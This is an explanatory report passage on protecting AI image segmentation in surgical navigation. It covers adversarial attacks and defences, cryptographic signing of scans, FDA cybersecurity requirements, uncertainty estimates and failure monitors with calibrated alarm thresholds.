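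The pair tried three defences that need no retraining. Smoothing the image before segmentation worked best against the speckle attack, raising the Dice score from 0.47 to 0.57 and recovering about a third of the loss. Averaging the network's output over several randomly altered copies of the image did slightly less well. None of the defences significantly changed Dice scores under the second attack. They barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images, so a manufacturer could reasonably include one, but the simulated attacker did not know about them, and an attacker who did might get around them.

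These attacks would be harder to carry out in an operating room. The attacker had up to 500 attempts per case and used the expert's outline to judge which attempt did the most damage. During live ultrasound, nobody has that outline, and the image changes whenever the probe moves. A CT scan that sits in an archive for a week before surgery gives an attacker more time.

Manufacturers can also include perturbed images in the training data, which is called adversarial training. *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) describes an addition to this method and reports better robustness on three medical datasets without losing accuracy on clean images.

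### Hashes, signatures and encryption

Cryptographic software checks whether an image file has changed since a trusted machine produced it, rather than judging whether the image looks false.

The first component is a hash, a type of checksum. The SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, and changing a single voxel changes about half of those bits. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. Simpler checksums called cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs) catch accidental transfer errors, but an attacker can easily produce an altered file that passes. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) tells manufacturers not to rely on CRCs for security.

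A hash that travels with the scan is not enough, because an attacker who can replace the scan can replace the hash too. A digital signature closes this gap:

1. The scanner calculates the hash of the finished scan.
2. It combines the hash with a private key, a secret number stored in the scanner, to produce the signature.
3. It sends the scan, the signature and a certificate. In the certificate, an organisation that the hospital trusts confirms which public key belongs to that scanner.
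4. The navigation computer checks the certificate, recalculates the hash from the file it received, and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches.

If anyone has changed a signed part of the file, the test fails. If the signature covers only the voxels, someone could still change the slice spacing in the header without failing the test, so the scanner needs to sign the relevant header fields as well.

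Encrypted transfer protects a scan only while it travels. In Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects online banking, two computers use certificates to establish who they are talking to, agree on a temporary key and encrypt everything they send. An eavesdropper can't read the scan, and the receiver will reject data that someone has altered on the way. However, someone with access to the archive could alter the scan there, and the archive would then send the altered version over a secure connection.

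The manufacturer signs each update to the software or model weights, and the device rejects any update without a valid signature. The device should also reject versions older than the one installed. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so without this check an attacker could reinstall it and bring the flaw back.

With secure start-up, the device also runs these checks every time it is switched on. A chip holds a public key that nobody can change. The chip uses the key to check the first small program that runs, which then checks the operating system, which in turn checks the navigation software and the model file. If a check fails, start-up stops. Stopping is safe before an operation but could be dangerous during one, and FDA advises manufacturers to plan how a device should respond to a failed check. A navigation system might sensibly respond by hiding the AI's masks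 and continuing to show the scan.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file was right when it was signed. The signature will still be valid if, before the file was signed, the scanner recorded the wrong slice spacing, the wrong patient was scanned, or AI reconstruction erased a tumour from an MRI. FDA says these methods "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity." A surgeon needs an independent source, such as live ultrasound, to catch an image that was wrong before it was signed.

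The same limit applies to deliberate attacks. An attacker who controls the scanner can alter a scan before the scanner signs it. A network trained on poisoned data will pass every signature check, because the manufacturer signed it in good faith.

Signatures stop matching when ordinary processing changes the data they cover, such as when an archive compresses a scan or corrects a misspelt name. The archive can sign the new version, but that signature can only show whether the file has changed since then. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) includes a profile that requires software to protect stored images against unauthorised changes and validate signatures "wherever possible", but vendors choose whether to claim conformance.

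Signatures would be particularly useful after a break-in. Mirsky and colleagues imagine a blackmailer who alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones. A hospital with signed scans could on its own find any that were altered after signing. The group also considered digital watermarks, hidden patterns that tampering would disturb, but found no medical products that used them. This may be because a watermark adds noise to the image.

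### How far hospitals use these protections

DICOM has supported TLS encryption since 1999 and also allows digital signatures inside image files, but hospitals have been slow to use either. In 2019 an archive supplier with more than 2,000 installations told Mirsky and colleagues that its hospitals did not encrypt traffic within the archive network because "it is not common practice". Some archive products did not support encryption. Some suppliers offered signatures, but the researchers had never seen a hospital archive use them.

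*Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* (a PACS is an image archive system) similarly concludes that many available protections are not commonly used. In AuntMinnie's *Cybersecurity remains a problem in radiology*, Oleg Pianykh of Massachusetts General Hospital explains that DICOM gained its security features only after hospitals had installed much equipment without them. Some suppliers still declare that their product follows none of DICOM's security profiles and assume that the hospital's network is secure. Old equipment also hinders improvements to the standard, and a draft supplement from DICOM (2026) lists support for older signatures and products as an open question.

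The most recent figures, from the security company Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, cover 3,627 DICOM servers that anyone could reach over the internet in November and December 2025. Only five (0.14%) used the network port for encrypted DICOM, and 99.56% accepted connections from a program using a default name.

These servers are unusual, since a well-run hospital does not expose its archive to the internet. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* that decoys set up to study attackers inflate published counts, so some may not be hospital servers. The scan identified no imaging machines directly, according to HIPAA Journal, although the exposed servers probably communicate with some. The figures are good evidence that badly protected servers exist, but they can't show what share of operating rooms receive scans over an unencrypted connection.

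### Demonstrations, known flaws and real attacks

The strongest demonstration in a working hospital is also from 2019, when Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered CT scans on a hospital's active network during a covert security test. This showed that the route from scanner to archive at that hospital was vulnerable to tampering.

Disclosed vulnerabilities are flaws in products that hospitals use. Trend Micro lists serious ones in the image viewer OsiriX, the open-source image server Orthanc, and DCMTK, a toolkit that developers build into imaging software. Their severity scores range from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10. The FDA also cites URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of flaws in components found in many kinds of medical device. A disclosed flaw may make an attack possible until the hospital installs a fix, but it is not evidence that an attack has happened.

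Confirmed attacks on hospitals are fairly common, but the examples FDA gives concern access to care. WannaCry, ransomware that encrypts files and demands payment, hit hospital systems and medical devices around the world. In 2020, a ransomware attack forced a German hospital to divert patients. FDA does not describe either attack as altering images.

FDA's examples and the TruDi reports and lawsuits include no documented case of surgical tampering. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a hospital that doesn't check signatures could easily mistake an altered scan for an ordinary error.

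### FDA's current requirements

FDA's current cybersecurity guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, differs little in substance from the previous version. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), FDA updated it to align it with a new quality management regulation, using a procedure meant for minor changes and clarifications.

The guidance is not binding, but it explains a binding law, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Since 29 March 2023, this section has applied to companies that seek authorisation for a "cyber device", meaning a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA considers a device with a USB port able to connect to the internet, even if engineers use the port only for servicing. On that reading, a planning system with a USB port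 would not be exempt just because it was kept off the network.

The manufacturer must give FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including how it will disclose them. It must maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance of security, and it must release patches on a regular schedule, or as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device. When someone discovers a flaw in a toolkit such as DCMTK, a hospital with that list can check whether its navigation system is affected.

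FDA's technical advice goes further than the law, recommending that devices accept only signed updates, check software and settings before running them, verify all incoming data, and store security logs off the device. Manufacturers may use other methods, but FDA can refuse clearance if the security is inadequate. FDA gives the example of nurses' station software that lacks the encryption needed to protect its alarms from a newly discovered threat.

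Two gaps matter for AI-enhanced devices. The law applies when a manufacturer makes a submission, so a navigation system authorised before March 2023 may not have to comply until a change requires a new submission. FDA also asks for less documentation when a change is unlikely to affect security, and gives the example of a new algorithm that doesn't change the software's structure or connections. A retrained network would often fit that description. Asking for less is reasonable for most purposes, since new weights don't open a new network connection, but retraining could also introduce poisoned data into the model.

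Section 524B applies to manufacturers and does not require hospitals to turn on the protections they have bought. A navigation system's ability to verify signatures is useless if the hospital's scanner doesn't sign its images.

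## Uncertainty estimates and unfamiliar images

A network may segment a scan badly because the image is blurred or unlike anything in the training data, even if the scan arrived complete, correctly described and validly signed. Software can try to recognise these cases by checking the network's own probabilities, measuring disagreement among several networks, or comparing the scan with the training images. In a large test on diagnostic CT and MRI, disagreement among five networks was a good guide to which segmentations were wrong, and a much better one than a single network's confidence.

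### Ambiguous images and gaps in training

The edge of a structure can be uncertain because the image doesn't show it clearly, as when streaks from metal cover a vertebra. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. More training can't remove it, but a better image may reduce it, for example one from a second scan or a different probe angle.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned. A network trained only on intact brains has never seen a resection cavity, so its output is less reliable there, even on a sharp scan that a surgeon could read easily. Training on images of cavities would reduce this uncertainty, but scanning the patient again would not.

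Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty overlap. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) classify unfamiliar anatomy, artefacts and shadows in fetal ultrasound as sources of epistemic uncertainty, but note that blur and low resolution could be aleatoric. A blurred cone-beam CT scan may both hide an edge (aleatoric) and differ from the scans the network learned from (epistemic).

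### Softmax entropy

For each voxel, a segmentation network calculates a raw score z for every label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the labels:

H = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

With two labels, such as "vessel" and "background", entropy runs from 0 bits, when one label has all the probability, to 1 bit, when each has half. If the network gives a voxel a 0.99 probability of being vessel, then:

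H = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

The entropy is 0.08 bits whether or not the voxel is vessel, because the formula doesn't include the true label. Softmax also divides all the probability among the network's labels. A network with no label for a retractor must therefore mark it as anatomy or background, and may do so with a probability of 0.99.

### Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

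Comparing several versions of a network can reveal gaps in the training data. The versions should agree when the data are sufficient to determine the answer, but may give different answers when they are not.

Monte Carlo dropout creates the versions from a single network. Dropout means switching off a random part of the network at each training step, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. With the Monte Carlo method, the software also leaves dropout on when it processes a patient's scan. It runs the scan T times, with different parts switched off each time, and averages the probabilities:

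p̄ = (1/T) Σ_t p_t

An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, which usually differ in their starting weights or their training scans. The software can average their probabilities in the same way, or it can let them vote. The disagreement at a voxel is the share of models that did not vote for the winning label:

U = 1 − (votes for the winning label / number of models)

If three of five models label a voxel as vessel and two label it as background, U is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Each model could still assign 99% probability to its own label, in which case the entropy of its prediction would be only 0.08 bits.

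The probabilities can also help separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t)

If four models each give a voxel a 0.5 probability of being vessel, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information, the difference between the entropy of the average and the average entropy of the individual predictions, is therefore 0. The predictions agree, so the uncertainty is attributed to ambiguity in the image. If two models instead give 0.99 and the other two give 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so mutual information is 0.92 bits. Almost all the uncertainty now comes from differences between the models, which suggests a gap in training.

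Neither dropout nor an ensemble can reveal an error that every version of the model makes. For example, both IMPACT-Seg networks labelled a chest CBCT scan one level off. If they shifted the labels in the same direction, comparing their outputs would have given little warning of the error.

### Calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. As Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, put it, predictions with a confidence of 70% should be correct 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts N predictions into groups of similar confidence, with n_m predictions in group m, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

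ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a network labels 800 voxels with 99% confidence and gets 97.5% of them right, and labels another 200 with 70% confidence and gets 60% right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.015 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.032.

Hémon and colleagues found that both of their networks were overconfident about individual voxels, even though they had tried to discourage this during training by spreading 2% of the target probability over all the labels. Another common correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax step. Engineers choose the constant using labelled images, so it may not suit images from a new scanner. Temperature scaling might also lower an unjustified 0.99 to 0.90, but it doesn't change which label is most probable, so the mask stays the same.

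Even perfect calibration does not show which voxels are wrong. Each of IMPACT-Seg's cubes measures 128 voxels per side and contains about 2.1 million voxels. If the network were perfectly calibrated and 99% confident in every voxel, about 21,000 would have the wrong label. Those errors might do no harm if they were scattered through the cube, but they could also make up a whole artery.

### IMPACT-Seg's failure-detection test

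Hémon's group trained five models of each network on different subsets of their collection. They tested several warning scores on 247 CT and 253 MRI scans from outside that collection. They counted a mask with a Dice score below 0.7 as a failure and averaged each warning score over all the voxels in the mask. The table gives the AUROC of each score for detecting failures of the three-dimensional network.

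| Warning score | CT | MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among five 3D models | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Disagreement between the 2.5D and 3D networks | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Size of the mask, with smaller masks ranked as riskier | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Entropy of one 3D model | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Entropy did worse than a rule that flagged small masks as unreliable without using the network's confidence. Structure size affects the Dice score but doesn't explain the success of the five-model vote. Among structures smaller than 10 ml, the vote still had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.70 for size.

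Entropy worked better for the 2.5D network, with an AUROC of 0.83 on both CT and MRI, although that network was less accurate. The 3D network was more confident, with an average entropy inside CT structures of 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.045 for the 2.5D network. Upgrading to a more accurate network could therefore weaken an alarm based on entropy, so manufacturers should retest the alarm after an upgrade.

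Two of the group's examples show how a single model can be confidently wrong. On a CT scan with a large mass beside the left kidney, the network marked 416 ml as kidney instead of 96 ml. On an MRI scan, it found only 26 ml of a 69 ml pancreas. Entropy stayed low in both cases, but the five models disagreed.

The group also calculated how many failures a person would find by reviewing the masks with the most disagreement first. For the 3D network, with CT and MRI combined:

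| Share of masks reviewed | Share of all failures found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 30% | 88% |

The failures in this table include the 88 structures that the network missed entirely. These had no mask, and therefore no score, so reviewing masks could not have found them. Reviewing 20% of the masks found 83% of the other failures. That would mean checking about ten masks per scan, slightly more than half of which would be failures.

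Missed structures are a serious gap, because the surgeon gets no outline and no warning. The models' votes might still help. If two of five models mark a vessel and three don't, the final mask is empty, but the two minority votes still show where the vessel might be. Software could look for clusters of such votes, or check the output against a list of structures the scan should contain. Neither check would work if all five models missed a structure that not every patient has, such as a tumour.

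All of these were diagnostic scans, and Hémon and colleagues did not validate the warning scores on CBCT. They suspect that some of the reference masks came from TotalSegmentator, because its Dice score was above 0.99 for 9.7% of the CT structures. Some of the failures may therefore be differences from that software's output rather than segmentation errors. A hospital would need a fixed alarm threshold, because it can't rank one patient's masks against hundreds of later ones. The group did not validate a threshold for clinical use.

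### Dropout and ensembles on breast ultrasound

In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Musah, Kalaiwo and colleagues (2025) tested dropout and ensembles on ultrasound images from an unfamiliar source. They trained networks to outline breast lesions in one public dataset, then tested them on 256 cases from another. Their Dice score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 for networks trained and tested on the second dataset.

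The first dataset contained duplicate images, some with different outlines, and the same image could end up in both the training and test sets. Cross-validation on the full dataset gave a Dice score of 0.75. After the group removed the duplicates, the score fell to between 0.71 and 0.72.

On the unfamiliar images, the three methods gave these results, with entropy and mutual information converted to bits:

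| Method | Mean entropy | Mean mutual information | ECE | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 runs | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.960 |
| Ensemble | 0.030 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.961 |
| Both, 15 runs | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.960 |

Lesions made up only 7% of the pixels, so an accuracy of 96% and a calibration error of 3% are less reassuring than they look. A network that marked nothing would have classified about 93% of the pixels correctly. The networks got 4% wrong, or about 3.4 million pixels, which is more than half as many as the 5.8 million lesion pixels. If most of the calibration error was overconfidence, the network with dropout was on average more than 99% confident while making these mistakes. Musah and colleagues recognise that background pixels inflate the accuracy and recommend calibration measures designed for segmentation.

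The group concludes that uncertainty rose on unfamiliar images and highlighted the unreliable areas. The paper gives average uncertainties only for the second dataset, so readers can't tell how large the rise was. The methods are easier to compare. Mutual information was about six times higher with the ensemble than with dropout alone, probably because separately trained networks differ more than versions of a single network. The ensemble also had the lowest calibration error, though only slightly.

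### Scoring an image against the training data

Software can also check whether a scan resembles the training images, without asking whether the mask is right. An image that doesn't resemble them is called out-of-distribution. A typical method has three steps:

1. Engineers run the training images through the network and save the features of each one, the list of numbers that the network calculates on the way to its answer.
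2. They fit a density function to the features. The density is high where many training images have similar features and low where few do.
3. For a new image, the software calculates the features and looks up the density. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the density, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers a flag.

Suppose a network used only one feature, graininess, and the training images had an average graininess of 10 with a standard deviation of 2. A new image with a graininess of 18 would be four standard deviations above the average, so its density would be very low. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of features, and they can give a strange image the features of a familiar one. Some methods constrain the network during training to make this less likely.

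Wong and colleagues compared two methods of this kind with six others, including entropy, dropout and an ensemble, on fetal ultrasound. They used classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. The training data came from a private collection of 8,963 images showing the fetal abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. Each classifier learned to identify the body part, the scanner model, the type of ultrasound image or the mother's body mass index group. The group trained classifiers five times for each method and task, for a total of 160.

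They then tested whether the uncertainty scores could separate familiar images from two kinds of unfamiliar ones. The first kind showed the same body parts but came from other sites, including African clinics with less advanced scanners. Classifiers trained to identify the scanner were best at detecting these images with almost every method, probably because they had learned to respond to texture and noise. The second kind showed other parts of the fetus. Classifiers trained to name the body part were by far the best at detecting these images when they came from the original collection, while the scanner classifiers were slightly better when they came from another site.

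The group also tested abstention, in which the software withholds its answer when the uncertainty score is too high. They measured the body-part classifier's accuracy on the remaining images. This time, that classifier's own uncertainty scores generally worked better than those of the scanner classifiers. An image from a different machine can be easy to classify, so abstaining only because the machine is unfamiliar discards correct answers.

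Wong and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a method according to its use. Engineers checking whether a hospital's images have changed need a score that detects unfamiliar images well, while a surgeon is more likely to need one that predicts whether a particular mask is wrong. The tests involved classifying diagnostic images, but the same distinction would apply to segmentation. A metal retractor at the edge of a CBCT could make the whole scan unfamiliar, yet the mask of a vertebra several centimetres away could still be accurate.

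### Paragon's proposal for checking each patient

*Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 paper from the US health policy think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes comparing each patient's image with the data used to develop a device before a doctor uses the device. The institute calls this Digital Similarity Analysis. The proposal covers AI devices that analyse medical images in general and does not focus on surgery.

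The tool would combine four measures:

- how similar the patient's image is to the training data as a whole
- what percentage of the training images are very similar to it
- how similar it is to the test data as a whole
- how similar it is to the closest single test image.

The test data would count for more, because the manufacturer used them to check that the device worked. If the tool flagged the image as an outlier, the doctor could choose not to use the device, ask for another check of its result, or use the result with less confidence.

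Comparing each patient with the training data is a sensible aim, because a training set can include many people of a patient's age and sex but no scans like theirs, perhaps because of an unusual spine or an old scanner. The manufacturer could also keep its training data confidential, since the comparison would run on its own computers or in a vendor's private cloud. Paragon expects a standard tool to cost small hospitals less than hiring consultants to assess each device.

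Paragon gives no test results, however, and says researchers still have to establish how different an image must be to justify a warning. It also acknowledges that a device will not necessarily fail on an outlier. The fetal-ultrasound results suggest that this could be a serious weakness, because the scores that best identified unfamiliar images were not the best predictors of errors.

The proposed measures could also give false reassurance. The tool would not copy the device's own feature calculations, partly to protect trade secrets, so it could miss a difference that affects the network's output. One of the suggested algorithms is the structural similarity index, which barely registered the changes that misled the network in Dietrich and McShannon's attack on thyroid ultrasound. Resemblance to a test image is reassuring only if the device handled that image well, and none of the four measures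 accounts for that. A better version might find the most similar test images and report how accurate the device had been on them.

Hospitals would have to upload the patient's image over the internet. This could work for a CT scan taken a week before surgery, but would be harder for a CBCT taken while the patient is under anaesthetic, and probably impractical for live ultrasound. Paragon suggests a pilot in the Veterans Health Administration, which has 1,380 health care facilities. A useful pilot would measure how often flagged and unflagged images each led to wrong results.

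### How long the calculations take

An ensemble has to process the scan once for each model. Hémon and colleagues timed theirs on a workstation graphics card. The last column below is the sum of the separate times for one 2.5D and one 3D model.

| Scan | One 3D model | Five 3D models | One 2.5D and one 3D model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBCT | 2.3 s | 6.1 s | 4.1 s |
| MRI | 2.6 s | 7.5 s | 4.6 s |
| Whole-body CT | 14.8 s | 54.5 s | 22.8 s |

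A surgeon could reasonably wait six seconds for a CBCT, and a whole-body CT is usually ready before the operation. The ensemble also needs about twice as much graphics memory (for CT, 8.2 GB rather than 4.4 GB), and an older navigation computer may not have that much.

Live ultrasound requires much faster processing. Musah and colleagues report that dropout and ensembles made their software 10 to 25 times slower. If one network took 20 milliseconds per frame, it could process 50 frames a second, but the slower versions would process only two to five. Density scores need only one run of the network, so they suit live images better. Wong's group also used a lightweight ensemble, a single network with several output sections that start from different random weights.

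A device could also treat the network's predictions on recent video frames as extra votes. Smith and Ferrie tested this on street scenes, with software that aligned the frames, and found that it helped in some configurations but often not enough to justify the extra computation. They also found that a single network was adequate for some tasks, while ensembles could perform significantly better under the right conditions. An ultrasound probe moves differently from a car, so a manufacturer would need to repeat the comparison on its own images.

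### Showing uncertainty to the surgeon

A blurred boundary shows where the edge of a structure might be. Software could fill the area inside all five models' outlines with a solid colour and fade it towards the outermost edge of any outline. The surgeon then decides how much of the faded band to treat as part of the structure. When avoiding an artery, the surgeon would be safer staying outside the whole band. When removing a tumour next to healthy brain, the surgeon has to weigh the risk of leaving some tumour behind against the risk of removing healthy tissue.

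This display can show doubtful edges but not wrong labels or missed structures. A vertebra with the wrong label can have a sharp boundary. A blurred edge is also a poor sign that the whole mask has failed, because edges are often uncertain even when the rest of the mask is good. When Hémon's group measured the 3D model's entropy only near the edges of masks, its AUROC for detecting failures was 0.55 on CT, slightly better than guessing, and 0.40 on MRI, which is worse than guessing.

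A warning leaves the mask on the screen and lets the surgeon decide whether to trust it, scan again or check the anatomy another way. It would be more useful if it gave a reason, because a second scan may solve the problem if the patient moved during the first, but probably not if the network has never trained on images with metal implants. Limiting warnings to structures near the planned path would also help, since a surgeon placing a screw in a lumbar vertebra does not need a warning about the spleen.

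Software can also withhold the mask, leaving the surgeon to find the structure on the plain scan. It has to display a notice that the mask was withheld, or the surgeon may think the structure is absent. Withholding removes good masks too. In the IMPACT-Seg test, hiding the 20% of masks with the most disagreement would have removed about 2,700 failures and about 2,400 masks that met the group's standard.

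## Separate failure monitors and alarm thresholds

A failure monitor is separate software that takes an image and its segmentation mask and estimates whether the mask is wrong. It can catch some errors that the segmentation network makes with high confidence, but someone has to set the level of estimated risk that triggers an alarm. In a test on degraded video from robotic surgery, a threshold that caught 90% of the failures also flagged 17.6% of the correct masks.

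### Checking a mask without an expert outline

*Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2017) proposed a way to estimate a mask's Dice score without an expert outline. The software trains a small classifier on the new image and its mask, as if the mask were correct, then runs the classifier on reference scans that experts have already outlined. If the mask is good, the classifier should do well on at least some of the reference scans, so its best Dice score there serves as the estimate for the new mask. A classifier trained on a mask that leaves out half the liver should do badly on all of them.

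*Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation* (2019) reported that the method it tested on heart MRI was 99% accurate at sorting masks into those above and below a Dice score of 0.70. Its estimates became less accurate as the masks got worse. It also took about 11 minutes per mask, which is too slow to use while a surgeon waits. *Real-time Prediction of Segmentation Quality* (2018) got estimates in milliseconds by training a network to predict the Dice score directly.

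Most newer monitors also learn from past errors. Engineers run the segmentation network on images that experts have outlined, record its errors, and train a second model to predict them. The segmentation network must not have been trained on these images, because its masks on training images are unrealistically good.

Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026) trained a monitor of this kind to predict which pixels of a mask are wrong (*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*). They tested it on photographs of skin lesions and on diagnostic breast ultrasound. When each method could flag 10% of an ultrasound image, the monitor found 43% of the wrong pixels away from the mask's edge, while entropy found 15%. The monitor scores every pixel in the image, so it can flag a missed lesion even when the mask is empty, which the mask-averaged scores that Hémon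 and colleagues tested could not do.

A monitor cannot detect a slipped marker from the image and the mask alone. It also needs tracking data or a second image for comparison.

### How TCSR-Monitor works

Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, introduced TCSR-Monitor in August 2026. It calculates 22 measures for each video frame:

| Group | Measures | Examples | Share of importance |
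|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 7 | Average probability inside the mask, average entropy | 57.9% |
| Image quality | 4 | Brightness, sharpness, contrast | 20.6% |
| Shape | 6 | Number of separate pieces, length of the outline | 16.5% |
| Change between frames | 5 | Overlap with the previous mask, movement of its centre | 5.0% |

If the mask of an instrument suddenly breaks into six pieces or jumps across the screen, it is probably wrong, even if the segmentation network assigns it 99% confidence. A model made of many small decision trees combines the measures into a risk score between 0 and 1. The last column shows how much each group of measures contributed to the trained model's predictions. The measures take about half a millisecond per frame to calculate, and the monitor doesn't need access to the segmentation network's weights.

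Pham and colleagues tested the monitor on a network that outlines surgical instruments in endoscopic video. Nobody has shown that it works on CT, MRI or ultrasound, or on masks of anatomy. Some of the measures would need replacing. For example, a single CT volume has no previous frame, and the monitor's measure of bright reflections has no equivalent on CT. Shape may also be less useful, because a tumour's outline is much harder to predict than a metal grasper's.

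The group defined failure using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover. It converts directly to the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

The study used two cut-offs for failure, an IoU below 0.5 (a Dice score below 0.67) and an IoU below 0.75 (a Dice score below 0.86).

### Results on degraded and ordinary video

The researchers degraded the test frames in six ways, including blur, noise and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. To check whether the monitor worked on unfamiliar types of corruption, they trained it on five types and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each type. Its AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.481 for entropy and 0.827 for a monitor trained on all six types. Entropy did slightly worse than guessing because the network often assigned higher confidence to its bad masks than to its good ones.

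A monitor could do well on this test just by recognising poor images, so Pham and colleagues ran another test using only degraded frames. The AUROC rose to 0.946, but this probably overstates the monitor's performance because it pools all five severities. Masks fail more often on badly degraded frames, so the monitor can still score well by recognising how degraded a frame is. Within a single severity, its AUROC was between 0.807 and 0.861, while entropy's was never above 0.505.

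The results on ordinary video are much less certain. All 825 test frames came from three surgical sequences, and only 14 of the masks had an IoU below 0.5. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.764 for entropy. Because frames from the same sequence resemble each other, the researchers calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole sequences. The 95% interval for the monitor's AUROC ran from 0.48 to 0.99, so it may do no better than guessing. Entropy had the higher AUPRC, 0.635 against the monitor's 0.468.

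Much of the monitor's advantage over entropy seems to come from making better use of the network's confidence. A version trained on the confidence measures alone did only modestly worse on unfamiliar corruption.

The monitor also did worse than entropy when the group applied it, without retraining, to SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model. At the 0.5 overlap threshold, entropy had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.896 for the monitor. SAM2's errors tended to come with high uncertainty, so the simpler method was enough. A monitor trained on SAM2's own masks had an AUROC of 0.997. Manufacturers should therefore compare any monitor with entropy on their own network.

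The researchers tried to test the monitor on a second dataset, of gallbladder operations, but the test failed because their software used the wrong label codes for the instruments. This left the reference mask empty in 58 of the 60 frames they checked. They reported the error but have not yet repeated the test.

### Conformal calibration

AUROC doesn't show where to set the alarm. Conformal calibration chooses the threshold from examples. Engineers collect masks that they know are wrong and that the monitor did not train on, then record the monitor's risk score for each. They choose the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate within a target α, because a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms. The standard version counts one extra miss to allow for the limited number of examples:

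(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With n = 99 wrong masks and a target of 10%, the threshold can miss at most nine, since (9 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.10. With fewer than nine wrong masks, no threshold meets the target, so the software has to flag everything.

The same approach can predict a range of Dice scores for each mask. *Conformal Performance Range Prediction for Segmentation Output Quality Control* (2024) sets the ranges so that the true score falls outside them in at most 10% of cases.

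The guarantee holds on average over many cases, not for any one patient. It also assumes that future cases and calibration cases are random draws from the same pool. Neighbouring video frames are not independent draws, so Pham and colleagues present their miss rates as measurements rather than guarantees.

Calibrated thresholds can fail under distribution shift, when new scans differ from those used for calibration. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer, 2026) set a threshold for each organ so that a CT network would miss no more than 10% of the organ's voxels on average. These thresholds met the target on other scans from the same collection. On 163 scans from a different collection, of cancer patients and people who had had organs partly or wholly removed, the network missed more than 10% in 7 of 12 organs. For the duodenum,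 the share missed rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. The adrenal glands met the target only because their threshold was zero, which marks the whole scan as adrenal gland.

The group could recalibrate the network for the liver, spleen, kidneys, stomach and bladder with 25 labelled scans from the new collection, a number that a hospital could realistically label. For the gallbladder, duodenum and adrenal glands, even 100 scans did not produce a usable threshold.

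Label shift can have the same effect. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee failed when only the mix of labels changed. A threshold calibrated on images from the start of a tumour operation may therefore not hold at the end.

### How an average hides misses

Pham and colleagues first calibrated a single threshold for TCSR-Monitor, which missed 10.0% of failures on degraded frames overall. They then calculated the miss rate at each severity and calibrated a separate threshold for each, a method called Mondrian calibration:

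| Severity of corruption | Missed, single threshold | Missed, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 50.5% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 9.9% |

With a single threshold, the monitor missed half of the failures at the mildest severity. Failures are less common there, so they have little effect on the average. A surgeon is also less likely to notice them, because the image still looks good.

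Separate thresholds fixed this imbalance but raised the false-alarm rate at the mildest severity from 12.8% to 58.7%, so the monitor flagged more than half of the correct masks. Across all severities, the rate rose from 17.6% to 34.2%. The method also requires knowing how badly each frame is degraded. The researchers knew this because they had degraded the frames themselves, but a device in an operating room would have to estimate it and would sometimes apply the wrong threshold.

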